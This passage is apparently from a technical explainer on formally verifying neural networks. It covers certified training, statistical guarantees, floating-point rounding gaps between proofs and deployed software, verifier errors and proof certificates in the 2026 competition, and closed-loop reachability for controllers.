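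The six networks together had 2,994 of these timeouts, which took about 830 hours. For the competition, Kaulen picked 60 of the queries, ranging from ones that took seconds to ones that had timed out. With an average limit of six minutes, α,β-CROWN decided 38 and SuperSimple 11, all of them counterexamples.

Kaulen and colleagues also doubt how much the training methods have improved in recent years, especially for large ε. Earlier papers usually compared one chosen setting of each method, and a different choice could change the ranking. When they searched the settings systematically, most methods did better than originally reported, and none was best in every case. SABR, which computes interval bounds on a smaller box around an attacked image, generally did best when standard accuracy mattered most, while MTL-IBP gave stronger guarantees. A team should therefore decide how much accuracy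 it can give up before it picks a method, and plan for many training runs.

Certified training is also used outside image tasks. The drone benchmark uses a controller that was trained with a related method, together with the function that demonstrates its stability, and α,β-CROWN decided all 80 queries.

### A smaller network, or a network in parts

Shrinking a network helps verification when it reduces the number of undecided ReLUs over the region in question, but helps less when it only saves storage. To save space, the traffic-sign networks store most of their weights as −1 or 1, but every attempt at a proof failed because of the sign functions that produce those values. The version that uses only such weights classified just 82% of German signs correctly. Another version reached 96%, but it takes larger images and adds a few thousand ordinary parameters.

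Changing a network's structure can be more effective than removing neurons. The two-level lattice networks in the first table compute a maximum of minimums of linear functions, a form that allows fast special-purpose algorithms. Five general-purpose tools decided all 32 queries about them, even though the largest network has 67 million parameters. The drone benchmark replaces the equations of motion with a shallow ReLU network so the verifier doesn't have to handle sines or cosines, but the proof then applies only to the approximated motion.

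Another idea is to cut the network in two and verify each part. Suppose that the first part computes z = h(x) and the second computes g(z). The team chooses a set Z of permitted intermediate values and proves that

for all x in X, h(x) is in Z;

for all z in Z, g(z) satisfies the output condition.

Together these prove the property for the whole network. The second part assumes what the first part guarantees, an arrangement engineers call a contract.

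Choosing Z is difficult. In the two-input example, one could split the network after the neurons p and q and let Z be the box where p is between 0 and 2 and q is between 0 and 1. The first proof succeeds, but the second fails because the box still contains the impossible pair p = 0 and q = 1. A useful contract would have to include the condition that p is never less than q. That condition makes the second proof trivial but moves all the difficulty into the first. In a deep network, thousands of intermediate values depend on each other, and nobody can identify by hand which relations matter.

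Contracts are more natural where an intermediate value already has a meaning. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests them for separate components, such as a perception network that guarantees a limit on its error and a planner that assumes this limit. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) derives the property that the network must satisfy from a safety requirement for the whole system. If a camera network is guaranteed to estimate the distance to an obstacle to within half a metre, the controller's proof needs one uncertain distance as an input instead of a million pixels. This makes the controller easy to verify but leaves the camera network as hard to verify as before.

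### More processors and better choices

Multiple GPUs help most when a team has many queries, since each GPU can work on a different one. They help less with a single hard query. If each additional undecided ReLU doubles the number of cases to check, a thousand GPUs can handle only about ten more undecided ReLUs than one GPU in the same time.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin used two GPUs for a different purpose, to fit larger networks into memory. They tried two methods:

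- One divides both the weights and the bound calculations. It cut peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 GB on a very wide network. In deep networks, though, it has to use plain intervals for some layers, which is where the loosening of 792 reported earlier came from.
- The other divides only the stored weights and reassembles each layer when the calculation reaches it. The bounds are identical to those from one GPU. Peak memory fell by 34–39% on wide networks when the verifier computed bounds without splitting.

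With branch and bound, the second method saved no memory, because the adjustable slopes take up most of it and each GPU still held its own copy of them. Peak memory rose slightly, from 1,537 to 1,541 MB per GPU. Early runs seemed to show a 27-fold advantage, but the researchers then noticed that the two set-ups were processing different amounts of work. They conclude that the next step is to divide the slopes between the GPUs.

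Better branching reduces the number of cases. If a verifier can finish after 15 levels of splitting instead of 20, it has up to 32 times fewer cases to check. Some tools estimate the effect of several possible splits before choosing one. NeuralSAT records combinations of ReLU states that cannot occur and skips every later case that contains one. In their report on the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues describe Clip-and-Verify, an addition to α,β-CROWN that removes the parts of a case already proved safe and tightens the bounds on the rest. On problems about the stability of controllers, it reduced both the size of the problem and the running time by more than half.

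All of this takes the verifier some time per case but requires almost no work from the user, since it comes with the next version of the tool. Unlike certified training and redesign, it also leaves the network and the property unchanged.

### Settling for a statistical guarantee

When no verifier finishes, a team can still make a precise statement about the network by sampling. The number of samples needed does not depend on the number of parameters or inputs, so sampling works for any network the team can run.

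A proof rules out every failure in the input region X. The simplest statistical guarantee establishes only, with a stated confidence, that

for x drawn at random from X, the output condition fails with probability at most δ.

If about 6,900 random inputs all satisfy the condition, the team can be 99.9% confident that the probability of failure is at most 0.1%, but X may still contain rare counterexamples.

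Conformal methods refine this idea. The team draws, say, 999 random inputs, scores each one by a measure such as how far the output lies from its expected value, and notes the largest score. Another input drawn in the same way will exceed that score with probability at most 1 in 1,000. This gives a range for the output without knowing the network's weights. According to Ladner and colleagues, the verifiers NNV and n2v both offer such a method for networks and input regions too large for their exact methods, and NNV's developers state that theirs gives only probabilistic guarantees. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* cites similar work on networks that label every pixel of an image.

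Randomised smoothing takes another route and changes the classifier. For each image, the system adds random noise many times, runs the network on every noisy copy and returns the most common class. Suppose that the noise has standard deviation σ and that the network gives the winning class with probability at least p, where p is more than one half. Then the system's answer stays the same for every change to the image whose overall size is less than

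R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the overall size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the inputs.

This part is a theorem and covers every change within R. Statistics are needed because the team has to estimate p. If σ is 0.25 and 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same class, the team can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives R ≈ 0.62. For an image with 1,024 inputs, like those in the Airbus runway trial, this R covers a change of about 0.019 in every pixel at once. For VGG-16's 150,528 inputs, it covers a change of only 0.0016, less than half the smallest step a normal camera can record.

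Smoothing has three further drawbacks. The guarantee applies to the noisy voting system, so the product must use that system instead of the original network. Every decision requires many runs of the network. The noise also makes some images harder to recognise, which lowers accuracy.

The main weakness of the simpler sampling methods is how they choose random inputs. For Elbit's blur queries, sampling 6,900 combinations of position, blur and intensity for each of the 1,251 undecided backgrounds would probably take less than a day, while the timeouts used about 5,000 GPU-hours. But random sampling may never find a failure that occurs only at one extreme of the permitted blur widths. Each sensor has its own fixed blur width, so an aircraft with a sensor at that extreme would have the problem on every flight.

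The permitted failure rate also has to suit the application. A controller that makes ten decisions a second and fails on 0.1% of its inputs would fail once every 100 seconds on average. To show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion, the team would need about 6.9 billion samples with no failures.

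## Does the proof hold for the software and hardware that actually run?

A property can still fail in the product after a verifier returns UNSAT, either because the proof assumes exact real arithmetic while the product rounds its calculations, or because the verifier has a bug. These two risks need separate remedies, since fixing one leaves the other in place.

### Why the same sum can give two answers

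Computers usually run networks with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant binary digits: 24 in the common 32-bit format and 53 in the 64-bit format. After each operation, the processor rounds the result to a number it can store. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, illustrate the consequences with sums of three numbers. In 64-bit arithmetic,

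(2^53 + 1) − 2^53 = 0

(2^53 − 2^53) + 1 = 1.

The number 2^53 + 1 needs 54 binary digits, so the first calculation loses the 1. The result depends on precision as well as order. For example, (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 gives 0 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit.

Rounding can break a proved property without such large numbers. In the two-input example, f = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), which by the case analysis equals either 2·x2 or x1 + x2, so f is positive whenever x2 is. But if x1 = 1 and x2 = 2^−30 (about one billionth), x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both round to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. The running network then outputs 0, which violates the property even though the proof is correct.

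Monotonicity can fail in the same way. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, an activation function that computes x/(|x| + 1) and, in exact arithmetic, never falls as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but the slightly larger input 15.00000286 gives 0.93749994. A property like Elbit's, that a brighter fire must never lower the detector's confidence, therefore needs a tolerance larger than the rounding error.

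A neuron in a real network may add up thousands of products, and the network file does not fix their order. The order can depend on the processor, the math library, the amount of memory and the batch size, which is the number of inputs the network processes at once. On parallel hardware, it may even change from one run to the next. Some libraries also compute convolutions by a different method, such as a Fourier transform, which also changes the rounding.

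### When the bounds cover the running network

Some verifiers guard against rounding in their own calculations by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the interval is certain to contain the exact value. Szász and colleagues prove that the interval can still miss the value the deployed software computes. Suppose a verifier evaluates 1 + 1 + 2^53 − 2^53 from left to right in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. Every step is exact, and the verifier correctly concludes that the sum is 2. If the deployed software starts with 2^53, adds the 1s one at a time and then subtracts 2^53, it loses both 1s to rounding and outputs 0.

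Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the difference arises in the deployed system. The bounds hold if that system always adds in the same known order and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding rules. If several orders are possible, the verifier has to find one that gives the smallest result and one that gives the largest. Simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, don't always find these orders, and Szász and colleagues suspect that the search is NP-hard.

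None of the eight verifiers tested on networks designed to expose the gap between proof and deployment covered every output that the networks could produce in use. The order of arithmetic operations was also easy to change by accident. Moving the same network from a CPU to a GPU, from one library to another, or from single inputs to batches of ten could change the order and, with it, the network's outputs.

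These worst cases don't show how often rounding invalidates a proof about an ordinary network. The risk is greatest when a team doesn't trust the supplier of the network or when the property holds with almost no margin.

### Leaving room for rounding

A team that can't control the order of additions can allow for all orders at once. A standard result in numerical analysis says that when a processor adds up n products, in any order, the rounding error is at most about

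n·u·S,

where u is the largest relative error of one rounding and S is the sum of the products' absolute values. In 32-bit arithmetic, u is about 0.00000006. For a neuron with 1,000 products and S = 100, the limit is about 0.006. A verifier could widen each neuron's bounds by this amount, and the proof would then cover every order of addition. The price is looser bounds, since actual rounding errors mostly cancel and are usually far smaller.

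In 16-bit half precision, the limit for the same neuron is about 49, which is too large to be useful. Many chips therefore store 16-bit weights but add up the products in 32 bits. The formula also doesn't cover the fast convolution methods, which don't add up the original products.

A less rigorous option is to measure the rounding error. The team runs the network on many inputs, both in 64-bit arithmetic and in its deployed form, and records the largest difference between the outputs. They then prove the property with a margin many times larger than that difference. Ordinary rounding is then very unlikely to violate the property, although this is not guaranteed.

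### Quantised networks

Many small devices avoid floating-point arithmetic by using quantised networks, which store weights and often intermediate values as small whole numbers with a scale factor. With a scale of 0.05, for example, a weight of 0.33 is stored as 7, which stands for 0.35. Quantisation produces a new network, so a proof about the original does not apply to it.

Quantisation does stop the order of addition from affecting the result, because adding whole numbers is exact unless the total overflows. A 32-bit total can hold about 131,000 products of two 8-bit numbers. Rounding then occurs only where the software scales the total back down, at a known point in the calculation. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic as a promising route to proofs that hold in practice. It gives every number the same number of digits after the point, and its rounding error has a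 known limit.

However, rounding to whole numbers turns a continuous function into a series of steps, and verifiers handle jumps badly. One workaround is to treat each rounding as an unknown error of up to half a step. This works while the steps are small, but the errors build up from layer to layer. It fails completely with the coarsest steps, where values can only be −1 or 1, as in the traffic-sign networks.

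Short floating-point formats don't have the same advantage. BFloat16, a 16-bit format, keeps only eight significant bits, so 256 + 1 rounds to 256 and the order of additions matters even more.

### Checking the code itself

Another approach is to verify the program that will run on the device. C code specifies the type of each number and the order of additions in each sum, as long as the compiler doesn't reorder the additions. CERN's PLCverif verified the cooling-tower controller this way, but that network has only 32 hidden neurons.

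General software verifiers cannot yet reliably check neural network code. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on their benchmark, *NeuroCodeBench 2.0*, whose C programs range from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Each program contains a property already known to hold or fail. The verifiers ran with the settings their developers had chosen for SV-COMP, the yearly software verification competition, but they reached no verdict on most of the programs, and about one verdict in five was wrong. They could not reliably check more than a single layer at a time.

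Verification is difficult partly because activation functions such as tanh call mathematical library functions whose exact rounding the C standard leaves to each implementation, so a verifier has to rely on assumptions about them. Manino and colleagues supplied explicit code for these functions, but the results barely improved. Most tools have since improved, greatly between 2023 and 2024, after an earlier version of the benchmark appeared, and more moderately after version 2.0 was released in late 2025.

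Trying every input is sometimes feasible, and it covers the running software completely. A single 32-bit input has about 4.3 billion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. Manino and colleagues established the correct answers for many of the smaller programs this way.

Elbit's brightness property also has one input, the factor s between 1 and 2, and the 32-bit format has only 8,388,609 numbers in that range. Running the detector on all of them would probably take minutes on a GPU for each sample. Unlike α,β-CROWN's proofs, the result would include every rounding error on that machine at that batch size. With two such inputs, though, there would be about 70 trillion combinations.

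### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

A verifier is a large program that often runs partly on a GPU and includes a commercial solver, and it can also be wrong about the exact network. Ladner and colleagues count an answer as an error if it is incorrect or if the tool reports a violation without a valid counterexample. They list the following errors in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026.

| Tool | Errors | Benchmarks where they occurred |
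|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | Most of those it entered |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on the sentence filter safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 on three others |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on slanted digits, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | Generated car pictures |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Each tool's error total counts invalid counterexamples and false proofs together. Agate's developer blames its errors on a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. A user would notice that fault on replaying one. A false proof is much worse because nothing looks wrong. The published figures don't show how many of NeuralSAT's 94 errors were false proofs. The penalties for those errors moved NeuralSAT from third place to fourth.

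The true number of errors may be higher. When the answer to a query is unknown, the organisers can expose a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. If no tool finds one, the false proof earns 10 points. ACT's 200 proofs on the vision transformers are therefore hard to judge.

Rounding also affects the judging. Besides requiring counterexamples to obey the input limits exactly, the organisers replay them in a fixed environment (ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, ONNX 1.21.0 and Python 3.12, on a CPU). If the replayed output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its answer can't count against a tool that claims a proof. The fixed environment makes verdicts repeatable, but they still depend on the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a counterexample very close to the boundary might be valid in one environment and invalid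 in another.

### Queries with known answers

A more direct test of a verifier is to give it queries with known answers. SoundnessBench, from the developers of α,β-CROWN, contains false properties with counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. According to Kaulen and colleagues, every query in the 2025 edition had a counterexample, so any claimed proof pointed to a bug. The 2026 edition has 60 queries, and tools proved 14 of them without contradiction. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, PyRAT found 7, and SuperSimple's basic search found none. A failed search is therefore not strong evidence that a property is true.

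The SAT ReLU benchmark encodes Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems as neural networks, the same approach used to prove that verification is NP-complete. Its contributor generated 50 problems with a solution and 50 without, and turned each into a small network. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, answered all 100 correctly.

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, generate true properties that they can make as hard as they like. One of their methods puts a layer in front of the network that replaces each input x with

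t + ReLU(a − x) + ReLU(x − b).

When x lies between a and b, both ReLUs output zero and the result is t. If the input region lies within these limits, the rest of the network, whatever its size, receives a constant, so the output can't change. A verifier that reports a counterexample here is wrong, and one that times out has failed to make use of that constant. Troxell and colleagues used tests of this type to find several problems with numerical tolerances and an implementation bug in popular verifiers.

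An engineer can easily copy both kinds of test. To create a false property, the engineer can run the network on one input in the region and set the output limit just below the result, which makes that input a counterexample. The engineer can also run the network on random inputs and check that every output lies within the verifier's bounds, apart from small rounding differences. ACT has a built-in check of this kind. These tests can reveal a bug, but passing them doesn't prove that there are none.

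### Proof certificates

A verifier can provide stronger evidence by producing a certificate with each UNSAT answer. The certificate records the steps of the proof, and a separate, much simpler program called a proof checker confirms them. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) explains that researchers chose this approach because a mature verifier is so complex that proving it correct would be close to infeasible.

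The two-input example shows what a certificate contains. To prove f ≥ −0.1, the verifier splits on the sign of x1 − x2. In the case x1 ≥ x2, the network obeys three equations:

f − p + q = 0

p − x1 − x2 = 0

q − x1 + x2 = 0.

Multiplying the three equations by 1, 1 and −1 and adding them gives f − 2·x2 = 0, so f = 2·x2. Since x2 is never negative, f can't be below −0.1. In the other case, the third equation is q = 0, and the same multipliers give f = x1 + x2, which is not negative either. The certificate consists of the split, the two lists of multipliers and a short step showing that p's input is never negative. Finding the right split and multipliers can take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication, addition and comparison.

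Farkas's lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that whenever a set of linear constraints contradicts itself, there are multipliers that prove the contradiction. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a full certificate as a tree that copies the verifier's search, with one list of multipliers for each final case. The checker can use exact fractions, so rounding in the verifier's solver no longer affects the verdict. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) states that the time to check one list grows in proportion to the number of non-zero coefficients and the length of the fractions.

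The main drawback of proof certificates is their size. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a certificate from Marabou grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. Recording the whole proof can take a lot of memory even for small networks. A query split into 50,000 cases would need up to 50,000 lists of multipliers.

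The checker is also a program and may have bugs, so Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a checker for Marabou's proofs in Imandra, a system for proving programs correct, and formally verified the checker. It doesn't support some basic shortcuts that verifiers use, which limits it to small networks.

*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) combines Marabou with a modern logic solver and writes its proof certificates in Alethe, a standard format that an existing checker, Carcara, can read. Nobody has formally verified Carcara, but it uses exact arithmetic and has far less code than the verifier. Carcara accepted over 99% of the certificates. PICID gave one wrong UNSAT answer, and the certificate showed which steps could have caused the error.

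PICID supports only ReLU networks, and its certificates don't cover Marabou's first stage, which simplifies the network and property and turns them into equations. A mistake there would produce a valid proof about the wrong equations. The certificates also assume exact real arithmetic, so they don't rule out errors caused by rounding in the deployed software. VNN-COMP doesn't yet require certificates, although its organisers say that requiring them is a long-term goal.

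### Proving part of a verifier correct

A central part of a verifier may be simple enough to prove correct even if the whole verifier is not. Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) proved such a part correct in *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*. They studied VERAPAK, a verifier that repeatedly cuts the input box into smaller boxes. If the cutting step lost a box, VERAPAK could declare a property proved without checking the whole region. They modelled this step in Dafny, a language for writing programs together with their proofs, and showed that the small boxes always cover the original and that the process ends.

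The model uses exact real numbers, but VERAPAK runs in floating-point Python, so even this proof does not fully carry over to the software. For example, when the range from 0 to 1 is cut into ten slices in 64-bit arithmetic, the published formula places the top of the sixth slice at 0.6 and the bottom of the seventh at 0.6000000000000001. The slices no longer cover every real number, though the gap is probably harmless because no 64-bit number lies inside it. To look for such mismatches, Davis and colleagues test the Python code on many generated cases and compare the results with the conditions in the Dafny model.

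### Trusting a verifier that an AI model wrote

Trust is a more pressing question for Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, because an AI model wrote most of it. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe, its developers, describe it as "vibe-coded", mainly with Claude Opus 4.8. It combines most of the known techniques, including bound propagation, mixed-integer programming and a branch-and-bound solver for GPUs that its developers call "maybe new".

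The AI-written verifier has a better record than many tools written by people. It doesn't appear in the table of errors. On SoundnessBench it decided 53 of the 60 queries without a mistake and finished ahead of α,β-CROWN, which decided 59 but lost points for one error. On this evidence, an AI-written verifier is not obviously less reliable than a human-written one.

But this evidence is weaker than it looks. The organisers replayed Vibecheck's 1,161 counterexamples, but accepting its 1,947 proofs requires trusting the tool. When Vibecheck found a counterexample itself, no proof was needed, so the competition could catch a false proof only on a query where Vibecheck's search failed and another tool had a valid counterexample. The totals for each benchmark imply at least 22 such queries: 14 on traffic signs, 6 on SoundnessBench and 2 on malware detection. Vibecheck correctly left all of them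 undecided. Even if they were a random sample, 22 successes would be consistent with an error rate of up to about 13% on queries of this kind.

The same problem affects every tool in the competition. It may be worse when nobody has read all the code closely, since a developer can keep fixing a program until it no longer contradicts the public benchmarks, and errors that those benchmarks don't reveal would remain. Agreement between two verifiers helps, but it helps less if they share methods. Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN adjust the slopes of their ReLU bounds in a similar way, and both use the Gurobi solver, so they could make the same mistake.

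If a verifier produces a certificate that an independent checker accepts, and the equations describe the right network, it doesn't matter who or what wrote the verifier. The developers' description of Vibecheck mentions no certificates. Until the fastest tools produce them, a team with an important proof should at least repeat it with a second verifier that works differently, even if that means proving the property for smaller regions.

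### What to record and fix

A proof is easier to rely on if the product always computes in the same way. The team should settle the following before it runs the final queries, and store them with the results:

- **Runtime version.** This includes the libraries, the compiler and its settings. An update may change the order of additions without changing the network file.
- **Hardware.** The exact processor and the number of parallel threads both matter. Results from a workstation GPU don't automatically apply to the chip in the product.
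- **Precision.** The record should give the number format of the inputs, the weights and the running totals, which may all differ.
- **Batch size.** If the product processes one image at a time, the final tests should too, even though larger batches would be faster.
- **Verifier.** Its version, settings and own arithmetic belong in the record. PyRAT's developers, for example, claim floating-point soundness for it only on a CPU.
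- **Margin.** The team should note how far the proved bound lies from the limit, and compare this with the rounding differences it has measured.

Many runtimes have a setting that forces the same order of operations every time. With it on, the same input should give exactly the same output on every run. If it doesn't, the order is still changing, and no verifier can model it. After any change to the runtime, hardware, precision or batch size, the team should replay its stored counterexamples and the inputs that came closest to violating the property. The old proof is still useful evidence if the outputs move by much less than the proved margin, but if the proof had no margin, even a change in the last digit can invalidate it.

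## What does a proof about one network say about the whole system?

A proof covers one function over one input region, so the system that uses the network can still fail even if the verifier is right and the deployed software rounds exactly as the proof assumes. In use, the network may receive inputs from outside that region, its outputs affect its later inputs, and engineers later replace its weights or its sensors.

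### Gaps between the sampled points

When teams can't prove a property for all operating conditions, they often prove local versions of it around test points, as Collins Aerospace did for its bearing network. The proofs cover only the boxes around those points.

The boxes may fill very little of the space. Suppose a network has five inputs, each between 0 and 1, and each box extends 0.05 to either side of a test point. One box takes up

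0.1^5 = 0.00001

of the input space, so 1,000 proofs cover at most 1% of it. For the elevator fault detector, with 187 inputs and ε = 0.01, one box takes up about 10^−318 of the space.

These volumes overstate the problem, because most combinations of 187 numbers could never come from an elevator. It is more useful to measure the share of new, real inputs that fall inside a verified box. If 990 of 1,000 independent new inputs fall inside, the team can be 95% confident that at least 98% of such inputs will. On the handwritten digits that Geng and colleagues used, however, proofs around the training images covered none of the test images.

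The usual measure of test coverage doesn't help for neural networks. Avionics developers normally have to show that their tests exercise every part of the code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

When a network has few inputs, a team can cover the whole input range by making the boxes touch. CERN's exhaustive test of the cooling-tower controller used 273,921 combinations of three temperatures, spaced 0.1 °C apart. Boxes extending 0.05 °C to either side of each combination would leave no gaps, so the local proofs would together cover the whole range. At one second per query this would take about three days, and larger boxes would save time wherever the network is far from a change of mode. The proof would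 fail in any box that contains a change of mode, however small the box, and an engineer would have to judge those boxes separately.

Another argument uses a limit on the network's slope. If the output changes by at most L per unit of input, and every operating input lies within a distance r of a tested one, then every output lies within L·r of a tested output. With L = 5 and r = 0.02, that distance is at most 0.1. But L has to hold everywhere, so it tends to be large, and when the network has many inputs, no realistic dataset is dense enough to make r small.

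Describing the region by a few physical numbers, as in the wildfire detector's blur queries, removes the gaps within one scene but not between scenes. Statistics can cover the remaining gaps on average if future scenes resemble the sampled ones. A new airport or an unusual winter breaks that assumption.

Training a network to satisfy the property does not close the gaps either. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* compares an ordinary network for the toy car with one whose training loss included the robustness condition. The second network satisfied the condition far more often on sampled images, but the verifier's guaranteed range for the track's horizontal position was 8 to 107 pixels, no narrower than the ordinary network's 9 to 107.

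### Following the system through time

A controller's output moves the machine, and the machine's new state becomes the controller's next input. Properties of this closed loop concern states over time. For example, a car that starts anywhere in a given region must keep a safe distance for the next five seconds.

To prove such a property, a tool computes the reachable states, meaning all the states the system could get into:

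1. Start with the region of possible initial states.
2. Bound the network's output over that region.
3. Use the equations of motion to enclose every state the machine can pass through before the network's next decision.
4. Check that this enclosure contains no unsafe state.
5. Take the enclosure at the moment of the next decision as the new region, and repeat.

To be safe, the enclosures have to be slightly too large, and the excess carries over into the next step. Suppose a system's state is one number x, initially between −1 and 1. At each step the controller outputs u = −0.5·x, and the next state is x + u, so the true state halves every time. But if the tool bounds u separately from x, it gets a range of −0.5 to 0.5 for u, and therefore −1.5 to 1.5 for x + u. After ten steps the true state is within 0.001 of zero, while the computed range is about −58 to 58.

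The solution, as inside a network, is to keep u as a formula in x so that the two terms partly cancel. Several tools do this by combining sloping bounds for the network with Taylor models for the machine. A Taylor model writes the state as a polynomial in the initial state, plus a small interval for the error. Some error remains at every step, and it compounds. If each step widens the enclosure by 1%, 50 steps widen it by a factor of 1.6 and 500 steps by a factor of 145. A wider enclosure also leaves more ReLUs undecided, so the next step adds more error.

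Most closed-loop proofs cover only a fixed period. Such a proof extends to all later times if the reachable states return to the initial region. In the example, an exact calculation shows that every state between −1 and 1 moves to one between −0.5 and 0.5. The new range is inside the original one, so the same proof applies at every later step.

### What the 2026 closed-loop competition could solve

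*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly yearly competition, with no ranking, for tools of this kind. In 2026, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks with controllers of at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Tools that verify a single network on its own have handled far larger networks, such as VGG-16.

Between them, the tools settled ten of the 12 benchmarks, in some cases by finding a violation. The table shows a selection.

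| System | Time covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 s | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Quadrotor climbing to a set height | 5 s | CORA proved it in 33 s and CROWN-Reach in 58 min |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 6 s | CROWN-Reach proved it in 135 s and CORA in 412 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, training on sets of states | 6 s | All four tools proved it, in 2 to 33 s |
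| Simple airplane model | 2 s | Three tools found a violation |
| Cart balancing a pole | 10 s | CORA proved it, but only for a smaller initial region |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | Undecided |

The quadrotor shows how much the size of the initial region matters. CROWN-Reach had to split the region into 1,024 parts, and a third tool, JuliaReach, succeeded only with each initial range 100 times narrower.

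The pole-balancing controller decides every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this frequency makes the bounds too loose. CORA reduced each of the four initial ranges to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the original region.

In the docking problem, the spacecraft's permitted speed depends on its distance from the target, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failures to this nonlinear rule. The initial region probably adds to the difficulty, because its fastest and closest starting state has a speed of 0.396 against a limit of 0.403 by the benchmark's formula, a margin of under 2%. JuliaReach did prove the rule after halving the range of starting velocities.

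The organisers reused all 12 benchmarks from 2025, and the set of solved problems hardly changed. JuliaReach became much faster on several of them, cutting one pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14.

### A correct network in an unsafe system, and the reverse

The cruise control property from earlier requires the acceleration to be zero or negative whenever the car is too close to the one in front. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s, 20 metres behind a car doing 20 m/s, and the network outputs an acceleration of −0.5 m/s². This output satisfies the property, but if the front car keeps its speed and the network keeps outputting the same acceleration, the cars collide after 2.1 seconds.

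A network can also violate its property while the whole system stays safe. Suppose a car doing 25 m/s is 30 metres behind one doing 20 m/s, which is closer than the rule allows. The network accelerates the rear car at 0.2 m/s² for a tenth of a second, then brakes at 2 m/s². The verifier correctly reports the acceleration as a counterexample, but the gap never falls below 23 metres.

A closed-loop proof covers both cases because it concerns the distance between the cars, but it has its own assumptions. In the competition's cruise control problem, the cars start 79 to 100 metres apart and the front car brakes at about 2 m/s². The proof ends after five seconds, when the front car is still travelling at more than 20 m/s, so it doesn't cover an emergency stop. It also assumes that the controller receives the exact distance and speeds, whereas a real one would rely on sensors.

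Timing alone can change whether a system meets its requirement. One controller in the competition has to bring a tilted pendulum to within one radian of upright after half a second. It succeeds when it makes a decision every 0.05 seconds and holds its output in between. The tool immrax can only model a controller that updates continuously, and with the same network it found a starting state from which the pendulum arrives too late. Any proof about the network alone would apply equally to both systems.

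A proof about the whole system can also depend on how a person is assumed to respond to the network. VerticalCAS, a system related to ACAS Xu, advises a pilot to climb or descend. In the benchmark, another aircraft is about 130 feet below, the pilot's own aircraft is descending towards it, and their heights must stay more than 100 feet apart for ten seconds. At an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second, the tools proved the property for a pilot who always chooses the middle of the permitted acceleration range, but found a violation for a pilot who always chooses the permitted acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together.

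At 28.5 feet per second, no network could satisfy the property. Even if the pilot immediately pulls up with the strongest acceleration in the benchmark, about 10.7 feet per second squared, the height difference falls below 100 feet within two seconds. The benchmark defines a near-collision as less than 100 feet of vertical separation and less than 500 feet of horizontal separation, but the property checks only the vertical part. The aircraft are still 23 seconds from meeting horizontally, so this is not a near-collision. An engineer who read only the word "falsified" might retrain the network needlessly.

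### After retraining or a change of sensor

A proof no longer applies once any weight in the network changes. Other changes leave the proof valid, but it may no longer cover the right situations.

| Change | Proof about the network alone | Closed-loop proof |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained weights | Lapses | Lapses |
| Sensor with larger errors | Still true, but the region may be too small | Lapses if it assumed smaller errors |
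| Different scaling of the inputs | Still true, but about different physical values | Lapses |
| Slower decisions or weaker brakes | Unaffected | Lapses |
| New site or climate | Still true, but may cover fewer real inputs | Still true if the initial region and equations of motion still fit |

Suppose CERN replaced thermometers accurate to 0.1 °C with ones accurate to 0.3 °C. The network would still be locally robust with ε = 0.1, but that ε would no longer cover the measurement error. Switching to more accurate thermometers would not require new proofs.

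After light retraining, a team may not have to start from nothing. One method is to keep the list of case splits from the old proof. The two-input network computed

f = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2),

and one split, on the sign of the second ReLU's input, proved f ≥ −0.1. Suppose that retraining changes the network to

f = ReLU(x1 + 0.98·x2) − ReLU(1.03·x1 − x2).

The same split still works. If the second ReLU is on, f = 1.98·x2 − 0.03·x1, which is at least −0.03. If it is off, f = x1 + 0.98·x2, which is never negative. The verifier has to bound both cases again, but it doesn't have to repeat the search for a good split, which may have taken hours on a hard query. If it can no longer prove one of the old cases, it can split that case further.

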